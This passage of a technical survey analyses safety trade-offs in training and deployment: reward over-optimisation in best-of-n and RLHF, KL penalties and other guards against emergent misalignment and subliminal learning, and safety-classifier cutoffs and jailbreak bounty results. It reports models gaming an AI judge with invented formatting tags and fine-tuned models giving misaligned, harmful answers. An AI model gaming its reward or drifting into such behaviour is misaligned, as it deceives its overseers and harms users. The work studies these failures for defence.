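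f can have more than one turning point even when the true reward is bounded, although Khalaf and colleagues claim it can't. Suppose answers are good between the 50th and 90th percentiles and again above the 99th, and bad everywhere else. The chance of picking a good one is 41% at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 29% at n = 25 and 87% at n = 200. A search for a point where the slope is zero could therefore return the worst n in this range. It's safer to plot the whole curve, and the sample already contains everything needed to calculate f at every n.

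In one synthetic test, the proxy and the true reward disagreed only about the top 5% of answers. A softer version of best-of-n, which picks high-scoring answers more often but not always, achieved about 10% higher true reward than the ordinary version when choosing from around 50 or more answers, once its strength was tuned. A larger test used proxies trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. The softer version found the peak in true reward in the cases where over-optimisation appeared.

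The main limitation is the need for samples scored with the true reward. In practice, the "true" reward usually comes from a more expensive reward model or a stronger AI judge, and the estimated turning point is only as accurate as those scores. The sample must also contain the answers that cause trouble. This is easy with best-of-n, which only selects from answers the original model can write, so one set of samples covers every n. Training can lead a model to write answers that would almost never appear in a sample from the original model.

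### Correcting the reward instead

The KL penalty applies equally to every kind of change in a model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as controlling "how far" a model moves but not "which directions". An alternative is to intervene only where the reward is likely to be wrong.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this for best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they treat its error as a sign that the reward is unreliable and subtract it from the score. On school maths problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem. With the correction, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512.

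The correction has its own strength parameter, the share of the weight given to caution instead of the reward. Accuracy at 512 answers was 72.5% with a share of 0.2, and between 79.8% and 81.0% for shares from 0.6 to 1, so setting it somewhat too high did little harm here. However, no strength setting can fix a proxy as bad as the reward model was on a set of harder reasoning problems, where ignoring it altogether gave 22.1% accuracy, compared with 11.0% for the combination and 1.7% for the reward model alone.

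Lee and colleagues keep the KL penalty but vary β for each pair of answers in DPO. During training, they estimate how well the model would separate the two answers if β were slightly lower or higher, and they change β for that pair if doing so would give a clearer separation. The average β over each batch becomes the starting β for the next. The estimate uses outputs that DPO already computes, so it adds almost no computation, and the resulting models beat most other direct methods on standard chatbot benchmarks. But the rule depends only on how well the model separates the training pairs, so it can't detect side effects, and Rafailov and colleagues found that this separation is a poor guide to quality.

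### Moving the reference model

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies two more alternatives. The first is reference resets, where training pauses at regular intervals and the current model becomes the new reference. In theory, two complete rounds at β should give the same model as one round at β/2, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again.

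In practice, resets worked better than any fixed β tested for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model as the judge, the model won 62% of comparisons with human-written references after ordinary training and 78% with resets. Resets also raised the win rates of two of the three other models by 8 to 16 percentage points, but made no real difference to the third, which already won 82%.

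Ackermann and colleagues argue that long training within each round settles the model in a flat region, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. A sharp peak in the proxy reward is suspicious because real quality rarely jumps between similar answers. Their other method, gradient regularisation, favours flat regions directly by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the reward's gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the weights. The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions rather than text, and the proxy reward could still be wrong in a flat region, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

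The table gives accuracy on school maths problems for two sizes of Qwen 2.5. In some runs a fixed rule checked the answer and its format. In others, a small language model with access to the correct answer gave the score.

| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
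| Fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from a rule that is hard to cheat, the KL penalty made no difference or hindered training. When the reward came from an AI judge, the larger model collapsed without the penalty. Models trained without it had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

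Another of their experiments bears on the claim that a KL penalty is just early stopping. They trained models to follow instructions, stopped every run early, and tuned the strength of each method separately. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, had a win rate of 44% without a penalty, 53% with a KL penalty and 59% with gradient regularisation. Early stopping was evidently not a full substitute for the KL penalty here. However, the stopping rule used the win rate on the training prompts, and a rule based on held-out prompts might have narrowed the gap.

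Both methods also let the model move far from the original. With resets, it can drift a little further in every round, and gradient regularisation doesn't limit the distance at all. The experiments measured how well the models did the task they were trained for, so the results don't show what else changed.

### The values in published recipes

The KL coefficients in use are small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives β = 0.04, taken from Shao and colleagues (2024), as typical of training on problems with checkable answers, and treats β = 1 as a severe stress test. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a penalty on the whole answer, β = 0.04 adds 25 to the log-odds of success at the optimum, which would raise the probability of success from one in a billion under the reference model to 98.6%. At such values the penalty barely limits where training could end up. Training is limited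 instead by which answers the model happens to try and when the developer stops.

Some recipes change β during training. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts β at 0.005, lowers it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removes the penalty after 80. The early penalty is there because, in a run without one, the model's entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. Accuracy then stopped improving because the model no longer tried different approaches. A small early penalty kept it exploring for longer. The schedule is therefore based on evidence, but only about accuracy, the target effect, and not about side effects.

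Others drop the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it so their models could move further from the starting point, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) supports dropping it on principle, calling it a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against dropping it because, with β = 0, the objective no longer refers to the original model, so nothing in it discourages the model from losing earlier abilities.

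The maths results above suggest that dropping the penalty is reasonable when a rule checks the answers and risky when a learned model does. But accuracy on maths problems doesn't measure what a model has forgotten elsewhere, and exploration, stability and room to improve don't limit side effects either. A developer who sets β = 0 still has to choose a strength, because the learning rate and the number of training steps determine how far the model moves. The operating point becomes the step at which the developer stops training.

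## Limiting unintended changes during fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on examples of one task. This can also change unrelated behaviour, so some developers add a guard to limit these side effects. The model picks up an unwanted trait if the guard is too weak, and doesn't learn the task if it is too strong. A strength of zero, which is usually the cautious setting for a steering coefficient, is risky here because it leaves the side effects unchecked.

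Researchers have tested methods for limiting unintended changes mainly on two problems. One is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to write code with hidden security flaws and then suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

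The other is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write number sequences. A "student" copy without those instructions then trained on the numbers. When asked about animals, the student mentioned owls in 31% of its answers on average, up from 1%, even though reading the training data would not have revealed the problem.

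### A KL penalty against subliminal learning

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a malicious teacher and added a KL penalty to the student's training. This kind of training has no reward, so the student minimises its error on the examples plus β times its KL divergence from the original model. The last row of the table shows their own method, corridor regularisation.

| Guard | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
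|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL, β = 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL, β = 1.0 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL, β = 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| KL, β = 2.0 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL, β = 5.0 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Corridor | 6.5% | 99.9% |

Above β = 0.5, misalignment falls by about two points for each point of accuracy lost, so the KL sweep has no obvious best setting. The choice depends on how much accuracy a developer would give up to avoid a misaligned answer.

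The misalignment rates are noisy, with three training runs per setting and 160 answers per run, and the corridor's 6.5% is not clearly different from the 9.9% at β = 2.0. The gap in accuracy is much clearer, but accuracy here means reproducing the teacher's numbers on the training examples, so some of the accuracy lost under the KL penalty may have been memorisation rather than skill.

### Restraining one direction

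Corridor regularisation penalises a change in the unwanted trait and leaves the model free to change in other ways. Before training, the researchers collect questions with two kinds of possible answer, some that show the trait and some that don't. They measure how the original model's log-probabilities for these answers shift when its instructions induce the trait. This gives a list of weights, w. During training they return to the same questions every five steps and calculate the drift

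δ = w · (ℓ − ℓ₀)

where ℓ holds the current log-probabilities and ℓ₀ the original ones. They then add a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ · max(0, |δ| − h)²

The corridor runs from −h to h, where h reflects how much the original model's results vary between questions. If h is 0.1, a drift of 0.08 incurs no penalty, while a drift of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.16λ. Like activation capping, the method acts only when the model leaves a permitted range.

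Liu and colleagues returned to the owl case and ran two controls to test how much depends on restraining the right direction. One restrained a random direction perpendicular to the owl direction. The other used the same questions but shuffled the animal labels before calculating the weights.

| Direction restrained | Owl preference | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 99.8% |
| Owl direction | 2.0% | 99.7% |
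| Direction from shuffled labels | 2.6% | 99.7% |
| Random direction | 13.0% | 99.8% |

The owl direction removed about 94% of the increase over the original model, one built from shuffled labels removed 90%, and a random direction removed 17%. The choice of direction matters, but the shuffled-label direction worked almost as well as the owl direction. Perhaps any direction built from answers about animals limits changes in animal preferences. Shuffling can also leave much of the original direction intact, as it did in Luo and colleagues' test of steering vectors.

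All three versions kept accuracy almost unchanged, so this result doesn't depend on knowing the right direction. A more likely reason is that the corridor measures drift on separate questions, whereas a KL penalty usually applies to the training text, where the model has to change to learn. A KL penalty on the corridor's questions would be a fairer comparison.

Preference for owls stayed at about 2% for values of the strength λ between 0.01 and 0.20, and halving or doubling the corridor's width made no clear difference either. But in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the method lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal experiments. For four of the five animals, ordinary training had left the preference below 1%, so there was almost nothing to prevent.

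In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found stronger evidence that the choice of direction matters for emergent misalignment. They compared a model with a misaligned copy and identified 20 internal features that could both cause and reverse the misalignment when steered. They then penalised changes in those features while training the model to give bad financial advice. The penalty reduced misaligned answers to other questions from 40% to 21% at a strength of 1,000 and to 2.8% at 100,000, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher strength. Penalising changes in random features gave partial protection or none.

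The same 20 features also worked when the model learned from bad advice on other subjects, such as health and law. However, misalignment gradually returned with more epochs (passes through the data), even at high strengths. The evidence suggests that other features in the same layer came to have the same effect. A strength that works for one epoch may therefore fail if training runs longer.

These targeted guards also work only if someone names the trait in advance. A KL penalty limits changes even in traits that nobody has thought of, which may justify some of its drawbacks when the training data come from an unfamiliar source.

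### Four guards and how their strengths were picked

Kaczér and colleagues compared several guards that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. Four of them have a strength parameter:

- **KL penalty:** β from 0.01 to 1.
- **Feature distance:** a penalty on the squared distance between the current and original activations, with weights from 0.01 to 1.
- **Preventive steering:** α times a vector for "evil" behaviour, added to the activations during training and removed afterwards, with α from 1 to 5. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training has less reason to build it into the weights.
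- **Interleaved data:** ordinary, harmless examples mixed into the training data, in amounts from 1% to 50% of the original set.

They chose β = 0.1 because it cut broad misalignment by about 90% while the model still learned some of the narrow task. For feature distance, they chose the largest weight, 1, because no weight they tried made much difference. Larger weights might have worked. They chose the largest steering coefficient, α = 5, because weaker steering protected less and sometimes produced more incoherent text. On the insecure code data, 55% of general answers were incoherent at α = 1, compared with 19% without a safeguard and 3% at α = 5. They chose 5% interleaved data because it worked reasonably well and added only 5% to the cost of training.

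These are sensible reasons, but the researchers chose the settings using the same questions they used to report the results, mostly from single runs. The best KL setting also differed between datasets. In the table, "broad" is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, which should be low. "Narrow" is the share of answers that show the flawed behaviour in the training data, which should stay high if the guard doesn't block learning.

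| β | Code: broad | Code: narrow | Legal advice: broad | Legal advice: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 51.6% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.5% | 0.04% | 0.6% |

For code, β = 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment with almost no downside. Raising it to 0.1 halved the narrow learning and brought little further benefit. For legal advice, 0.03 was far too weak.

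The effect of interleaved data also depended on the model. The best version left out refusals and used examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. With 5% interleaved data, broad misalignment after training on bad medical advice was 1.5% in a model with 7 billion parameters but 7.9% in one with 32 billion. The larger model needed 20% interleaved data to bring misalignment down to 1.2%.

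### Costs on harmless tasks

The researchers then applied the guards to three tasks with nothing to guard against: arithmetic with the meanings of + and × swapped, answering questions in Faroese (a language with about 70,000 speakers), and school maths, which a smaller model learned by reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy.

| Training | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
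| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| No guard | 30% | 42% | 91% |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 0% | 45% | 88% |
| Preventive steering, α = 5 | 35% | 49% | 38% |
| Random interleaved data, 5% | 29% | 41% | 91% |

The KL penalty completely stopped the model from learning swapped arithmetic but did not harm its Faroese. Preventive steering improved the Faroese result consistently over five runs, but left the model much worse at school maths than no training at all. The maths training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers, and with the "evil" vector switched on it produced few correct ones. Even steering at α = 1 left it no better than the untrained model.

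Preventive steering can also affect safety in ways these tests don't measure. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) varied α from 0 to 3 in three models during training on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within a sweep, and coherence held steady or rose slightly.

Refusals changed far more. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination cut the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that succeeded from 72% to 4%, while the hallucination score was still 77%. This side effect was welcome, and much of it may have come from undoing damage the training data had caused. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering against sycophancy raised compliance with unsafe prompts from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, while the HarmBench success rate ended where it had started, at 48%. These are single runs, but a developer who checked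 only MMLU and coherence would have missed both changes.

### When to apply the penalty and when to stop

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, describe liminal training, which holds β at 1 for the first of three epochs and then lowers it steadily to zero. They tested it on five models that learned maths from the worked solutions of a teacher model with a favourite animal. On average, the schedule cut the rise in the probability of naming that animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, and the models kept almost all of their gain in maths (22.2 points instead of 23.0). However, Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points in maths.

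In a further experiment, they compared schedules by training a small model on maths solutions written in French. The aim was for the model to learn the maths but still answer English questions in English.

| KL schedule | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| β = 1 in the first epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| β = 1, then falling to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
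| β = 1 throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| β = 1 in the last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The original model scored 29.3% in maths and appeared to answer in French 5.5% of the time, partly because the language detector made mistakes. An early penalty therefore gave almost full protection and kept most of the learning. The comparison with the late penalty isn't entirely fair, because the French figures are averages over all of training, including two epochs before the late penalty began. They don't show how often the finished model answered in French.

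It is unclear why an early penalty should keep working after it is removed. Once β reaches zero, nothing in the objective favours the original model, so the protection must come from the path training took. Longer training might undo this protection. The researchers couldn't reliably induce misalignment in these models, so their results concern preferences and style.

Stopping training early is another way to limit unintended changes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved checkpoints every five steps while training models to write insecure code, and found that on average 93% of the learning came before emergent misalignment appeared. In 71% of cases, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment entirely while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. But this requires testing every checkpoint for misalignment. Yanagisawa and colleagues stopped training when the error on held-out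 examples levelled off, but the models still acquired the teacher model's traits.

### How far the task has to move the model

The Faroese and arithmetic results look contradictory, since the untrained model scored zero on both. But a score of zero doesn't show how unlikely the model found the right answers. Suppose the correct next token has probability q in the original model. Training with a KL penalty on that text is at its optimum when the new probability p satisfies

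ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + 1/(βp)

At β = 1, a token with an initial probability of 10% rises to 48%, but one that starts at one in a million reaches only 9%. The Faroese answers are short passages copied from a text, so the original model may have already given the right words a reasonable probability. Swapped arithmetic, however, requires the model to write numbers that it has learned are wrong.

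This can't be the whole explanation. At β = 0.1, the value used in the experiment, even the one-in-a-million token should reach a probability of 69% at the optimum. An answer needs several such tokens in a row, though, and one epoch may not have been enough to reach that optimum.

A KL penalty therefore hinders learning more when the legitimate task requires a larger change to the model, so a β tuned on one task may not suit another. On Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.1 removed about 90% of the broad misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, while β = 1 removed only a third in Liu and colleagues', which used different data and ten epochs instead of one. A company that set β = 0.1 for every customer would not harm the one training a Faroese assistant, but a customer teaching the model an unusual notation might pay for a model that had not learned it.

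## Refusal thresholds and classifier cutoffs

A classifier cutoff decides which of the model's answers reach the user, whereas steering, KL penalties and the guards used in fine-tuning all change the model itself. Developers can move the cutoff without retraining, and it produces only two kinds of error, so the best setting follows from a short calculation. But the inputs to that calculation are hard to estimate, because harmful requests that get past the classifier are rare and nobody has flagged them. Harmless requests that it blocks are easier to find, since they turn up in ordinary traffic every day and users complain about them.

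### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a classifier gives an exchange (a request and its answer) a probability p of being harmful. Blocking a harmless exchange costs c_FP, and letting a harmful one through costs c_FN. The expected cost is (1 − p)·c_FP if the developer blocks the exchange and p·c_FN if they allow it, so blocking is better when

p > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN)

If missing a harmful exchange is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a developer should block any exchange with more than about a 1% chance (1/101) of being harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the cutoff falls to about 0.01%, and the developer should block even an exchange that has a 99.9% chance of being harmless. Nobody can say which ratio is closer to the truth for help with a weapon, so the right cutoff is uncertain by a factor of 100.

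The harm from wrongly blocking a request depends on what the user gets instead. When a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a less capable Claude model normally answers. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that users should compare being sent to the older model 5% of the time with having to use it all the time, because Fable with loose safeguards was never an option. This is a good argument for launching with a strict cutoff, but it doesn't help in choosing between two strict cutoffs. The fallback also doesn't always work. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test run through Anthropic's coding tool, blocked requests produced an error, which could halt a longer job shared between several agents.

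The harm from a miss is even harder to estimate, because one leaked answer may be useless without the others. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, illustrate this with a scientific process of many steps. They assume that someone with an unguarded model completes each step 95% of the time. With the classifiers in place, they assume the person gets a full answer 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which cuts success to 77% per step. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. Real steps are not independent, and people can recover from a bad answer by asking again, so the true reduction may be much smaller. But if the example is even roughly right, a single miss does little damage and an attack that works every time does a great deal, so no single value of c_FN fits both.

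The rule also requires p to be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of exchanges with p = 0.01 really are harmful. A classifier's raw score rarely has this property, because developers train it on far more harmful examples than it will meet in use. The correction multiplies the odds:

real odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in real traffic/odds of harm in training)

Suppose half of a classifier's training examples were harmful, but only 1 in 100,000 real exchanges is. A score of 0.99 means the odds that an exchange is harmful are 99 to 1 in training but about 1 to 1,000 in use, a probability of about 0.001. The developer should block a real exchange with that score if allowing a harmful exchange is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and allow it if allowing a harmful exchange is only 100 times as bad.

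### A budget for false positives

Any particular weighting of missed harms against wrongful refusals is hard to defend, so developers usually set a limit on the false positive rate and catch as much harm as they can within it. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used two classifiers. One reads the request, and the other scores the answer after every token so it can stop the model midway. They tried many pairs of cutoffs and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. They could also wrongly block at most 5% of WildChat's single questions.

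A budget needs only a sample of harmless conversations, with no estimate of costs or of how common harm is. Conformal methods can even attach a statistical guarantee to it, provided future traffic resembles the sample. But every budget implies a cost ratio. If a fraction π of exchanges is harmful, and scores right at the cutoff are L times as common among harmful exchanges as among harmless ones, the developer is acting as if

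c_FN/c_FP = (1 − π)/(πL)

With L = 10, the implied ratio is about 10,000 if one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and about 100,000 if one in a million is. Two developers with the same budget and equally good classifiers may therefore be weighting a miss very differently.

A fixed budget also doesn't account for how dangerous the model is. Under the cost rule, a more capable model needs a lower cutoff because a miss does more harm. Anthropic reports making this kind of adjustment for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so the company chose "a wider safety margin" and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless work.

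### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on conversations that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed 23.7% more compute and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

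The best-known result from the same paper comes from a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak. The system with the 0.38-point increase faced only automated attacks. The researchers replayed a sample of the human attacks against an improved version with a false positive rate of about 1.74%, and it blocked more of them than the prototype had. But the attackers had designed their prompts to beat the prototype, and might have done better against the improved version if they could have adapted to it.

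Besides moving the cutoffs, the researchers reduced refusals by giving the classifiers many more examples of permitted topics. In a separate test, such examples improved jailbreak detection by over 40% at the same false positive limits, a gain that changing the cutoffs could not have produced.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's next generation of classifiers, which judge each answer together with the request that led to it, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set the cutoffs of the early versions so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. To save compute, they built a cascade in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The pair therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the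 large one on everything.

The first cutoff in a cascade can be very strict, because flagging an exchange there only sends it to a larger classifier. It needs to be strict because exchanges that aren't flagged never reach the larger classifier. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations that adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month in shadow deployment, where the classifiers score live traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

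This figure and the 0.38% come from different samples and different versions of the older system, so comparing them may overstate the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with their own cutoffs, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system refuses about a third less than that. The reduction in compute is far larger, since the new system adds only 3.5% as much overhead as the rebuilt one.

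The cutoffs also produced different refusal rates on different sets of conversations. The rebuilt system and the first of the new designs had the same refusal budget of 0.1% on WildChat, but in production one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

### How much more robust is the newer system?

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version. Cunningham and colleagues count a serious vulnerability when a single attack gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column of the table gives the 95% Poisson interval, which assumes that these discoveries occur randomly at a constant rate.

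| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) |
| Request and answer judged together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) |
| Final version with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |

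The researchers conclude from the first two rows that the new design had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query. But the intervals overlap almost entirely and have the same upper end. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 25% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, gives better evidence, since a gap that large would arise by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. The company would need about 2.5 million queries on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the rate.

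Even these intervals are probably too narrow. An attacker sends many related queries while working on one idea, so the queries are not independent. The bounties, the questions and the models behind the classifiers also changed between rounds. A public contest may not attract the best attackers. No participant got the two-stage cascade to answer every question in full detail, but experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and considerable effort.

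A developer deciding whether to relax a cutoff can measure the reduction in false positives almost exactly, from millions of ordinary conversations, but must estimate the increase in missed harm from a handful of events. The benefit of relaxing the cutoff will therefore nearly always look better established than the harm, even when the harm is greater.

### What rare harm does to the numbers

Even a false positive rate of 0.05% matters, because harmful exchanges are rarer still. The next table assumes a classifier that catches 95% of harmful exchanges and gives its precision, the share of blocked exchanges that are harmful. The classifier wrongly blocks about 500 exchanges per million at a false positive rate of 0.05%, and about 3,800 at 0.38%.

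| Harmful exchanges per million | Correctly blocked | Precision at 0.05% | Precision at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 95 | 16% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 66% | 20% |

The classifier can be worth using despite its low precision. With 10 harmful exchanges per million and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it wrongly blocks about 53 exchanges for each harmful one it stops, which is worthwhile if a miss is even 100 times as bad as a wrongful block. Precision matters more when deciding what to do after a block. In this example, a company that banned every account its classifier flagged would be wrong 98% of the time.

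To choose between two cutoffs, a developer should compare only the differences between them. Suppose that tightening the cutoff raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38% and the share of harmful exchanges caught from 95% to 98%. Per million exchanges, 10 of them harmful, this blocks another 3,300 harmless exchanges and stops another 0.3 harmful ones. The change is worth making only if missing a harmful exchange is more than 11,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A developer whose estimates of that ratio run from 100 to 10,000 should leave the cutoff where it is. With 100 harmful exchanges per million, the break-even ratio drops to 1,100, which is within the developer's range, so the better choice is no longer clear.

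The number of harmful exchanges is very uncertain, and they are hard to count even after the fact. McPhillips's (2026) CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes a review of 30 days of activity on Anthropic's models. The company found about 35 research efforts of possible concern but could not be sure whether the people behind them meant harm. If investigators with a month of records can't determine intent, a classifier given one conversation will often be unable to.

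### Who gets blocked

An average false positive rate doesn't show how unevenly the errors are distributed. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, which are mostly at school and college level, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If advanced chemistry made up one exchange in 1,000, blocking 26% of it would add just 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, even though a chemist would find the system close to unusable.

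Ordinary chemistry fell in between. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes come partly from the classifier's limited ability to tell which advanced chemistry is dangerous.

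The outside test of Fable 5 found a much sharper divide. The tester took 120 harmless MMLU questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, and counted how many the classifiers blocked under the strict settings used at launch.

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
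| Maths, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. An older Claude model answered all 120 questions. The samples are small, so the difference between school biology and virology could be chance, but the gap between biology and philosophy could not. Anthropic's figure for the same model, under 5% of sessions, doesn't show that a biology student might have every question blocked.

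The August update removed most of the blocks on everyday biology, so the remaining burden fell on professionals. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company reasons that the same work can be both useful and dangerous, as when scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Its false positive figures exclude these requests because it blocks them intentionally, but the blocks hinder a vaccine researcher as much as false positives would.

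Changing what counts as harmful can also make a classifier appear more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop came from better classifiers, and part came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the safeguards had previously blocked. Both changes helped security professionals, but only the better classifiers reduced error. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) still went to a weaker model.

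The same announcement allows a rough estimate of how much the blocks lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the model scored 55.8% with its public safeguards and 60.9% with the looser ones for vetted users. The safeguards probably account for most of this 5-point gap, even though a weaker model took over the blocked tasks.

Blocks have continued to fall. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The overall percentage doesn't show whether the people blocked most often benefited most.

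### Different cutoffs for different users

Developers can help researchers without loosening the cutoff for everyone by finding out who the researchers are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations working in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions.

The cost rule supports this. Suppose a request is 50 times as common among people planning harm as among everyone else, and one user in 100,000 is planning harm. Then p is about 0.0005, and a cutoff of 0.0001 blocks the request. If vetting makes a harmful purpose 100 times less likely, p falls to 0.000005 and the same request gets through, with no change in the cost ratio.

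It is unclear how much vetting lowers the probability. The people in the cases McPhillips describes were "working scientists", so profession alone may be weak evidence of good intentions. Vetting also favours those who can get through it. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations had access, and a student or independent researcher elsewhere still faced the public cutoff.

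### The model's own refusals

Classifiers block requests in addition to those the model itself refuses, and published over-refusal rates often cover only the model's refusals. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported "very low rates of over-refusal" while the classifiers were blocking almost all biology requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 likewise reports an over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent Claude model. Measuring how often users fail to get an answer requires counting both model refusals and classifier blocks.

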